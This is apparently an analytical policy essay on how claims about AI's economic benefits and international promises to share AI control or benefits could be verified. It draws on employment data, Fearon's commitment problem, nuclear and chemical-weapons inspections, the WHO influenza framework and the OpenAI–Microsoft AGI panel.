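AI developers' profits are an equally poor guide to who gains from AI. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, but its customers presumably expected to gain at least as much as they paid, and its shareholders could gain from a rising share price.

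Free chatbots produce benefits that have no price. Economists can estimate these by asking users how much they would have to be paid to give up a chatbot for a month, then paying some of them to do so. If 10 million people each wanted $20 on average, the benefit would be worth $2.4 billion a year. But rich people can ask for more than poor people to give up the same help, so the total gives their gains more weight. The total also leaves out harm to others, such as an illustrator who loses commissions because people generate pictures for free.

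### How the choice of group, period and baseline decides the answer

A particular group can easily lose even when there is a gain on average. All the figures below come from the same ADP sample and cover November 2022 to June 2026.

| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs | +4% |
| Workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths | +10% |
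| All workers aged 22 to 25 | −2% |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths | −11% |

An AI company could truthfully quote the first row of the table, and a students' union could truthfully quote the last. Young people make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses hardly affect the total. Sex matters as well as age. At every age, women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's, and average employment fell more steeply for young women than for young men.

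The size of the loss also depends on the starting date. During the pandemic, employment of young workers boomed in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points from its mid-2020 peak, but only about 17 from its level in 2018 and 2019, because the first 13 points of the fall undid the boom. It is also uncertain when AI began to affect employment. Good Morning America reports that in February the Stanford researchers broadened their estimate of the start to include dates as late as 2024.

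Measuring over a short period may exaggerate the losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) examines how existing and new firms contributed to American employment after 1978, and argues that job losses appear before job creation. Someone who checked after three years might count the jobs that existing firms had cut but miss those that new firms had yet to create. But a company could use the same argument to postpone judgement indefinitely, so the parties need to choose the assessment date in advance.

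Researchers can also change their measure between versions of a paper. Earlier versions of the Stanford paper led with declines of 13% and then 16%, both adjusted for events at individual firms. The latest leads with a simpler comparison, which gives declines of 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose the change and explain it, but in a dispute between a company and its critics, each side would suspect the other of choosing the measure that helped its own case.

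### What to agree before deployment

Rost and Stephany published their predictions before analysing their results. One prediction was that managers would expect AI to increase the hiring of experienced workers. Managers instead expected such hiring to fall, although by less than the hiring of beginners. Because the prediction was public, any reader can see that it was wrong.

People who disagree about a new AI product could do the same. Suppose a developer promises that its product will not reduce young people's earnings in a particular country. Before the launch, a verifier could require:

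- a named group, such as everyone who leaves education there in the next two years
- one main measure, such as total earnings over three years, and the size of fall that would break the promise
- a baseline from several years before the launch, and a comparison group
- access to payroll or tax records that the developer doesn't control
- a date for publishing the result, whatever it is

The group studied has to include people who never find a job. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, those who lose most will never appear on the firms' payrolls, but tax records could show that they earned little or nothing. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) offers a good way to define exposure to AI for such a group. It rates each college subject by the jobs its graduates took before AI spread, so later decisions to adopt AI can't affect which students count as exposed.

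Some countries already have suitable records. Lambert and Schindler describe a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that linked surveys of AI use to government employment records. The study found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

The best evidence would come from a random rollout. A company with 200 offices could let the verifier pick 100 at random to receive an AI product now, while the rest waited a year. Remote work, interest rates and education would then affect both groups about equally, so a large difference in hiring would probably be due to AI. If the company can't give the product to 100 offices at once, it can introduce it in stages, in random order.

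A random rollout can still give the wrong answer. Managers in the waiting offices might stop hiring because they know AI is coming, which would hide some of the loss. Offices with AI might also take customers from those without it, so part of their gain would be the other offices' loss. A one-year delay is too short to measure effects that take ten years, and it is too late to randomise access to products that hundreds of millions of people already use.

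### Claims that stay untestable

No study can test whether AI benefits all of humanity on balance, because there is no comparison group, as even people who never use AI live with its effects on prices, jobs, politics and war. Adding up those effects also requires judging how much a farmer's gain should count against a translator's loss, which data cannot settle. A developer's claim that its existence makes the world better off is even harder to test, because it depends on what rivals would have built instead.

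A verifier can still test much narrower claims, such as whether farmers who received AI weather forecasts earned more than farmers on the waiting list.

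## Could states check a promise to share control or benefits?

Inspectors could check whether a state that leads in AI is sharing chips, access or money today, but not whether it will still do so in ten years, when it may be far stronger than the states that relied on its promise. Some proposals for AI governance depend on such a promise. A lagging state would give up trying to build the most advanced systems, and the leader would share the gains with it in return.

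### Why rivals may fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why even rational leaders may fail to reach one.

One reason is that each state knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve, and has an incentive to mislead. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence, but Russia would not have believed a mere claim of strength, and revealing Japan's war plan might have ruined it. Verification can help if a state can prove a fact about itself without showing its enemy how to defeat it.

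The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a state can't bind itself to keep a deal it will later have reason to break. No court can force a great power to keep its word, so a deal may fail even when both sides know all the facts. A declining state may attack because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects the other side to invade.

Fearon's model shows this with simple arithmetic. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 unit a year for ever, and both value each year's benefits 10% less than the previous year's. The whole prize is worth 10 units. The weaker state (the rival) has a 50% chance of winning a war this year but only 20% from next year on. The winner takes everything, and fighting costs the rival 1 unit.

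- If the rival fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
- If it waits, the leader can give it at most this year's whole prize, worth 1. From next year the leader need only match what the rival could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

The rival does better by attacking, although a permanent equal split would give each side 5. The leader might sincerely offer that split today, but next year it would gain by cutting the rival's share. The rival would still do better by attacking even if an inspector confirmed every number in the example.

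The result depends on how much damage war would do. If fighting did the rival more than 4 units of damage, it would do better to wait. War between nuclear powers could easily do that much, so a lagging nuclear state might turn to racing, theft or sabotage instead. But *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, argues that both of Fearon's reasons, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before one state develops AI far beyond human abilities. The argument depends on the rival expecting a large and lasting shift in power. Fearon doubts that fear of such a shift alone caused the First World War, though he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk it.

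Concessions by the weaker side raise the same difficulty. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted tiny Finnish islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A state that closed its leading AI project in return for benefits would similarly weaken its position in every later negotiation.

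Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible goods are really commitment problems. Being first to build an advanced AI system is an indivisible good because only one state can be first. That state could compensate the others, but they might not believe its promise to do so.

### What could a leading state share, and take back?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes three forms of benefit sharing: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds such as profits or tax revenue. The table divides these further and gives example checks for each.

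| Form | What the leader provides | What an inspector could count | How the leader could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Chips in the recipient's country | Chips on site and their serial numbers | It can't easily remove them, but can stop repairs, software updates and replacements |
| Resources | Cloud computing | Hours of chip time delivered | At once, from a distance |
| Resources | Training and technical knowledge | People trained, documents and datasets delivered | It can stop teaching, but people keep what they have learned |
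| Access | Use of a model on the developer's servers | Working accounts, model versions, prices, refusals | At once, from a distance |
| Access | A copy of the model weights | A file whose hash matches the original | Hardly at all, though it can withhold newer models |
| Profits | Cash | Matching bank records | It can stop the next payment |
| Profits | Shares in AI companies | Registered shares, voting rights, dividends | Its government can freeze them or change the law |

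Cloud computing is fairly easy to count and very easy to withdraw. Dennis and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage because the provider can adjust access as needs change. They also warn that a country could come to rely on foreign AI for its economy and public services, and the provider could then threaten to cut it off. A provider can withdraw access to stop misuse, but it can also use that power to coerce an honest recipient.

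Even if a state delivers everything it promised, the recipient can gain little. Chips are of limited use without trained staff, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. A fixed amount also loses value as the leader advances. Suppose a leader with 1 million chips promises 100,000 to another state. If the leader's stock later grows to 10 million, the promised chips will equal a hundredth of it instead of a tenth. Promising a fixed percentage would solve this, but inspectors would then have to count all the leader's chips, including those at military sites.

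States can measure a benefit without being able to make anyone provide it. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. According to Dennis and colleagues, only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded that target in 2023. The figures are public, but nobody can compel the other 26 countries to give more.

Two proposals combine sharing with limits on dangerous AI. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a 2025 paper by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. These aims can conflict, because sharing model weights and expertise can spread dangerous capabilities and is hard to reverse. In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe proposes a coalition of states,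 probably led by the United States. Its members would regulate AI at home, keep harmful capabilities from spreading and share benefits, partly to compensate one another for the burden of regulation.

A state that broke the coalition's rules could lose its benefits, which is a good reason to obey. The other members have less power to threaten the leader this way, because it supplies most of the benefits. They could stop cooperating if the leader stopped sharing, but by then it might no longer need them.

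### When inspectors could learn too much

Checking any of these promises requires a state to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often have a reason to refuse even when they are keeping their promises. Inspections open enough to reveal cheating may also expose secrets that would help an enemy. A deal that relies on inspectors must give them enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

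A simplified version of their model shows how benefits affect this choice. Suppose a state that secretly broke an AI agreement would have a 20% chance of gaining an advantage worth 50 units, and trying would cost it 2. The expected gain from cheating is 0.20 × 50 − 2 = 8. If it complies, it receives benefits worth 20. It would lose these if the attempt succeeded, because the new advantage would be obvious, or if inspectors caught it first. If *d* is the chance that inspectors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded, complying is at least as good as cheating when

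(0.20 + 0.80 × *d*) × 20 ≥ 8,

which means that *d* must be at least 25%. If the benefits were worth only 10, it would have to be at least 75%.

If any inspection with more than a 60% chance of catching a cheat would reveal too much about the state's defences, only the larger reward makes a deal possible. Generous benefits can therefore make up for weaker inspections, but only if the state expects to keep receiving them. A leader whose promises nobody believes would have to demand more intrusive inspections.

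Between the world wars, the great powers faced this trade-off. They limited large warships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see such ships under construction for years. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers worried that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship. But its chips can do civilian or military work, much as a factory could make airliners or bombers, and outsiders can't tell which by looking at the building.

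Iraq shows how badly states can misread a refusal. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at presidential palaces and at the security office that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

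Coe and Vaynman think that sufficiently intrusive inspections could have established the truth and prevented the war. They point to the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion. That search is only modest support for their view, because Saddam's government was no longer there to refuse inspectors. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so even a perfect inspection would not have removed the commitment problem.

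Better equipment can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. American negotiators later proposed inspecting a single production site, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Both sides knew some violations might escape notice, but they judged the checks good enough for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

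### Would the United States and China let inspectors in?

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would need large investments in equipment. They propose a jointly inspected data centre that, like the missile sensor, would reveal only whether confidential information complied with the rules.

Barnett is more worried that major powers will refuse intrusive checks, especially at military data centres and secret research programmes. This concern is largely compatible with the work of Harack and colleagues, who mainly ask what inspectors could establish if states cooperated. An agreement can be verifiable in principle but not in practice if neither side will open the sites that matter most.

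Barnett still classes such a refusal as reversible, because leaders might accept inspectors if they thought the alternative was a race to catastrophe. He cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which Washington and Moscow accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He suggests that if states didn't trust any method of monitoring chips in use, they could switch them off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would expose very few secrets, but the states would give up the benefits of using the chips.

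However, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the last of the START treaties, in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. A state can therefore withdraw inspection rights just when its rival most needs reassurance.

Politics may affect the chances of an agreement as much as technology does. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or domestic unrest can make arms control possible. States that previously expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. If she is right, diplomats should prepare inspection plans before the other side shows any sign of accepting them.

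On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). An incident channel carries only what each government chooses to report, so it isn't verification. The dialogue could lead to verification only if the two governments agreed on who may inspect what, and on what happens if one of them refuses.

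### Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known bargain that combines restraint, inspection and benefits. Most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the treaty's nuclear-armed members promise to negotiate disarmament.

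Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors mostly measured the nuclear material that states had declared and compared it with the records to see if any was missing. Iraq passed these checks while secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors regularly visited. The IAEA could in principle request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information about where to look.

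The scale of the programme became clear only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Coe and Vaynman note that even then, Iraq hid parts of its weapons programmes for years, and that inspectors learned of them only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to adopt. Those that do must declare more of their nuclear activities, including some research and equipment manufacturing. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples that may contain traces of undeclared enrichment. A state can restrict what inspectors see to protect its secrets, provided that the inspectors can still answer their question another way.

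Broader powers still don't guarantee entry. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared North Korean sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

Inspectors of AI would have the same difficulty with undeclared sites, and they would often have less physical evidence. Enriching uranium can leave particles that survive cleaning, but a state could train a model, copy the weights to a disk and wipe the computers. The Additional Protocol is therefore a better guide to writing rules on access than to estimating the chance of catching a violation.

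Nuclear inspections are also one-sided. The IAEA checks whether the weaker states have kept their promise, but no inspector has equivalent powers to check whether the nuclear powers are sharing enough technology or negotiating disarmament in good faith. Dennis and colleagues note that this inequality has become more contentious over time. Under an AI treaty on this model, inspectors could count every chip in the recipient countries, while the leader would itself report whether it had kept its promise.

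### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

The World Health Organization's pandemic influenza framework gives the weaker side more to bargain with. In 2007 Indonesia was withholding samples of a dangerous bird flu virus, objecting that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. The WHO's members agreed on the framework in 2011.

Countries send virus samples to a network of laboratories that the WHO coordinates. Before a vaccine manufacturer receives any of this material, it must sign a contract with the WHO and choose commitments from a list. It can promise, for example, to donate at least 10% of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic, or to reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices. Manufacturers that use the network also help fund it and pandemic preparation, with a combined target of $28 million a year.

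An auditor can trace the samples, read the contracts and count the annual payments. Whether manufacturers will deliver the promised vaccines is much less certain, because there has been no influenza pandemic since the framework began. When one comes, they will owe doses to the WHO at the same time that their own governments most want those doses.

Those governments are not parties to the contracts. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, Australia's government had the manufacturer CSL meet Australian needs before it exported doses to the United States. An AI developer could likewise promise access in good faith and then have to cut it off, as Anthropic did when it received the American order of June 2026. Both the developer and its government therefore need to sign a promise of access.

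The framework also has a gap, because its contracts cover physical samples but a laboratory can send a virus's genetic sequence as a computer file. A manufacturer that can work from the sequence may never need to receive a sample and sign a contract. Tracking model weights poses a similar problem, since they can also be sent as files.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, think benefit sharing has generally done little to correct imbalances of power. Poorer countries have usually not received the products that researchers elsewhere developed from their genetic resources, and most have gained little from the promise that space exploration would benefit everyone. Indonesia was able to win concessions because other countries needed its samples. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India might have similar leverage over AI companies because its market is so large,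 though a leader in AI that depended less on foreign customers would be harder to influence.

### Devices that make a promise harder to break

An **advance transfer** gives the weaker state something lasting before the leader grows stronger. In the numerical example, the rival would rather wait than fight if the leader gave it enough capability to keep at least a 44% chance of winning. Money alone might not be enough, since a stronger leader could later demand it back. Fearon finds a precedent in the European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

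For AI, this could mean that the leader delivers chips and trains engineers before the other state closes its own project. The leader would then have to trust the other state not to keep the chips and restart the project. Smaller steps reduce the risk to both. For example, the leader might deliver 10,000 chips each time inspectors confirm that the other state has closed another site. This works as long as no single step is decisive, so it suits chips better than a dangerous model, which the leader can't deliver in parts.

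In **escrow**, a third party holds an asset until someone meets an agreed condition. In January 1981, the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money became available for the agreed payments once Algeria confirmed that 52 American hostages had left Iran.

That arrangement covered one exchange, which everyone could see happen. A promise to share AI profits for 30 years would need repeated deposits, and the leader could stop making them. China would also have little reason to trust a fund held in New York, since Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian reserves in 2022.

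**Shared keys** could give two states joint control of a data centre, with important jobs running only if both approve. If the hardware could enforce each state's veto, neither would have to trust the other to respect it. But the veto would cover only that hardware, and Barnett points out that a developer could extract a copy of the weights even from secure hardware. The leader could run that copy elsewhere, so the states would also need reliable checks for undeclared chips. Shared keys could also protect a recipient, if the supplier needed the recipient's key to shut down the recipient's data centre.

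**Joint ownership** lets the weaker state's benefits grow with the leader's. Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. But a shareholder may have no control over what it partly owns. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment company with its plant in France. Iran stopped its payments after the 1979 revolution, and when it later asked for enriched uranium, France refused to deliver any.

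Urenco, another enrichment company, began as a joint project of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, and has plants in all three countries. If one partner broke the agreement, the others would still have working plants on their own territory. The equivalent for AI would be jointly owned data centres in several countries, each with current model weights and staff who could run the models without outside help. This would protect the weaker states much better than dividends would, but the leading state would have to give up much of its lead while it still had a reason to bargain.

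## What happens when a party rejects the verifier's finding?

A finding usually ends a dispute only if both sides accepted the verifier, its method and its standard of proof before they knew the result. Otherwise, the losing side can attack whichever of these looks weakest instead of responding to the evidence. Rival states are especially likely to do this because they can rarely be forced to accept a ruling, but companies with a binding contract can do it too.

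### Facts, judgement and enforcement

After an accusation, somebody has to establish the facts, for example whether a data centre ran a training job its owner never declared. Somebody then has to judge whether this broke the agreement, which might exempt medical research or small jobs. If it did, somebody has to impose a consequence, such as stopping chip deliveries.

If one body does all of this, the people who first suspected a violation also decide whether they were right. The accused party has less reason to let in inspectors who can punish it for what they see. The body might also adjust its findings to suit the penalty it wants, for example by calling clear evidence "inconclusive" to avoid the sanctions that would follow.

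Even a clear ruling may achieve little if nobody enforces it. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to compensate Britain after mines in Albanian waters wrecked one British destroyer and damaged another. Albania didn't pay until the 1990s.

### The panel that would have verified artificial general intelligence

OpenAI once had all three jobs in its partnership with Microsoft. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide this. If OpenAI's board decided that it had, the company could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about these terms in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

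They had more reason to worry in February 2025, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". According to Futurism, Microsoft could have sued if OpenAI had declared AGI in bad faith, but the case might have been long.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. The table compares the terms OpenAI (2025) announced then with those of April 2026.

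| Right or duty | When it would end, October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | When the panel verifies AGI | After 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Microsoft can use OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verifies AGI, or after 2030 if that is sooner | OpenAI is winding down transfers, except what Microsoft needs for its products |
| Microsoft's licence is exclusive | At AGI, with no mention of who decides | Exclusivity has ended |
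| Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, even if AGI comes first | After 2032 |
| Limits on the computing power Microsoft may use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | When OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

The October terms used three triggers: AGI itself, OpenAI's declaration of it, and the panel's verification. If the panel had rejected a declaration, the revenue share would have continued, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the limits on Microsoft's own models would have returned.

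OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its sales, so it would have saved $2 billion on every $10 billion of sales after verification, although the agreement spread the payments over a longer period. This gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI early and Microsoft a motive to dispute the declaration. The announced terms gave Microsoft no way to ask the panel for a finding if OpenAI did not declare AGI.

The announcement dealt with the panel in one sentence, as TechRadar pointed out. It didn't explain who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see, how sure they had to be, or whether either company could appeal. The Decoder objected that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision.

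The test for AGI was also unclear. The companies' 2019 contract, made public as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in techyes, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that a 2023 agreement used a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors.

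These tests could easily give opposite answers. A popular chatbot might earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most work, while a system that did outperform them might earn little because rivals had forced prices down. Even the 2019 wording leaves the panel a lot to decide, including whether physical work counts. Experts who counted it might reject a system that experts who considered only office work would accept. In February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) said the contractual definition and the process had not changed, but it described neither.

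The panel probably no longer has a purpose. The amendment OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026 doesn't mention AGI or the panel, and makes the revenue payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped it. The arrangement had lasted six months, and OpenAI had announced no formal declaration for the panel to verify.

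A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Replacing a disputed finding with a date and a cap was sensible for a payment, because both companies can tell when a date has passed. But the original clause also let OpenAI's board keep AGI from a commercial partner, which a date can't do.

### How the OPCW came to name those responsible in Syria

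The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty that bans these weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, during its civil war. From 2015 to 2017, a joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations (UN) investigated who was behind several chemical attacks there. It found Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and for using the nerve agent sarin in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

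Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the UN Security Council, according to Oman Observer's *OPCW can now identify users of toxic arms*. In April 2018 it also vetoed an American proposal for a new investigative body, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. The United States had fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, more than six months before the joint team reported who was responsible.

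Britain and 30 other countries took the matter to a conference of the OPCW's members, where no state has a veto. The conference passed Britain's proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to the research institute SIPRI. In that decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the conference told the OPCW's permanent staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria.

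The OPCW divided the work between a Fact-Finding Mission, which establishes whether an attack took place, and a newer Investigation and Identification Team, which establishes who carried it out. The newer team can take only cases in which the Mission found it at least likely that chemical weapons were used and the old joint team reached no conclusion on blame. According to OPCW (2019), the newer team works under the director-general's authority, so the separation is only partial.

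The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The investigators could not visit the town, and Syria refused to cooperate. They interviewed witnesses, reviewed laboratory results from samples and munition fragments, studied satellite images and consulted outside experts. They also considered whether someone had staged the attacks. They concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once.

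This standard is common in international fact-finding but lower than the one required for a criminal conviction. The team stressed that it was not a court and could not make a final finding that Syria had broken the treaty. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) notes that the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

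### How Syria and its allies replied

Most public objections in 2018 concerned the investigators' right to investigate. In *Explanation of Vote* (2018), Syria's representative, Al-Sabbagh, said the decision was politicised and had no legal basis in the treaty. Russia agreed, and *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (Russian Embassy in Nepal, 2018) adds that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the work of the joint team, which it had not set up.

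The legal objection has some basis, because the treaty doesn't expressly tell the OPCW's staff to name perpetrators. The conference relied on its broad powers to consider any matter within the treaty's scope and to review compliance. Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that only the Security Council could legitimately create a body to assign blame, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. That would have made an independent finding almost impossible, because Russia could have vetoed any investigator likely to blame its ally.

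The dispute also affected the treaty's other business. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that members could not agree on a final document that November, partly because Syria opposed any mention of the joint team's findings.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, voted to condemn Syria over Ltamenah, as HSToday reports. It gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office. The suspension was a real penalty, but mild for the use of sarin. Only the Security Council could have imposed binding sanctions on Syria, and Russia could still veto them.

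The findings may matter more later. The 2018 decision requires the OPCW to preserve its information and share it with a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new government promised to cooperate with the OPCW, so investigators could seek evidence that Assad's government had withheld.

### Choices to make before a dispute

An agreement can let each side appoint one expert and have those two choose a third. This makes it harder for either side to call the panel biased, but the first two may support whoever appointed them and leave the third to decide alone. A neutral body could appoint all three, if the parties can find one they trust. Many of the experts best qualified to review a finding on AGI have worked for the developers or own shares in them, so the parties should also agree on which ties disqualify someone. Letting the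 developer choose the auditor is quickest, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is weak. One reason to place it on the accuser is that an honest state can't prove it has no hidden chips anywhere. But the accused controls the records and sites, which favors placing the burden there instead. A reasonable compromise is to have the accuser present specific evidence first, which the accused must then explain. A developer that claims to have built AGI should bear the burden itself, since it made the claim and has the system.

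Refused access is harder to interpret. Every violator will refuse if refusal never counts against a state, but if refusal counts as proof of guilt, inspectors can find an honest state guilty by demanding to see its military secrets. The earlier case of Iraq shows how misleading a refusal can be. The parties may also dispute who refused. A national statement defending Syria, published by OPCW (2018), blames hostile states and their "proxies on the ground" for keeping inspectors away from the alleged sites.

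In the case over mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of the area didn't shift the burden of proof onto Albania. But because Britain could not easily gather direct evidence there, the court let Britain rely more on inference, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Britain refused to give the court naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court didn't treat that refusal as proof against Britain.

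Secret evidence creates a similar conflict. Publishing an intercepted message may expose the source, but a state can't answer evidence it has never seen. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim relied heavily on a defector known as Curveball, and it was false. Someone outside the agency that supplies secret evidence should therefore test it.

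British courts sometimes use special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance. They can see secret evidence and challenge it for the accused, but normally can't discuss it with the accused afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that detainees must still learn enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. An AI agreement could copy this by giving each side a cleared specialist and a summary of the allegation. If the accuser won't allow even a summary, the evidence could still guide inspectors but shouldn't support a penalty.

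Appeals correct mistakes, but they also give a violator time to train another model. Courts reviewing commercial arbitration usually look for problems such as bias, fraud or arbitrators exceeding their powers, rather than reopening the facts. An AI agreement could limit appeals in the same way and keep temporary restrictions in force during an appeal. The chemical weapons treaty gives states less recourse, because they can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both agree.

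The OPCW's experience in Douma, another Syrian town, is a good argument for publishing dissent. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon there. An internal engineering assessment that leaked two months later suggested that someone had probably placed two gas cylinders by hand, while the official account was compatible with the cylinders having fallen from the air. Russia and Syria used the assessment to argue that the attack was staged.

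The OPCW's director-general said in 2020 that the dissenting inspectors' views lacked supporting evidence, and the Investigation and Identification Team later concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders. If the OPCW had published the inspectors' objections in 2019, with its reasons for rejecting them, the leak would probably have been less damaging. But named dissenters may come under pressure from their governments, and an accused state will quote them however weak their arguments are. Withholding their names would reduce that pressure.

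### What one body of evidence can justify

An inspection does much less harm to an innocent state than an embargo, so it should require less evidence. If *p* is the chance that the accusation is true, a response is worthwhile when

*p* × (benefit if true) > (1 − *p*) × (harm if false).

The minimum chance is therefore the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. The values in this table are invented.

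| Response | Harm if the accusation is false | Benefit if it is true | Minimum chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect at short notice | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Suspend chip deliveries | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Impose a full embargo | 50 | 20 | 71% |

Suppose satellite images and purchase records suggest a 30% chance that a state has a hidden data centre. That justifies an inspection, but not a suspension of deliveries or an embargo. If the state refuses the inspection, and guilty states are twice as likely to refuse as innocent ones, the chance rises to about 46%. The other parties can then reasonably suspend deliveries, but they still lack the evidence for an embargo.

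If the state instead admits the inspectors, they might find evidence, such as unexplained high-capacity power lines, that is eight times as likely at a site with a hidden data centre as at one without. That would raise the chance of a hidden data centre from 30% to about 77%, enough for an embargo. An innocent state therefore has a good reason to open the site, unless the inspection would expose secrets it values more than the deliveries.
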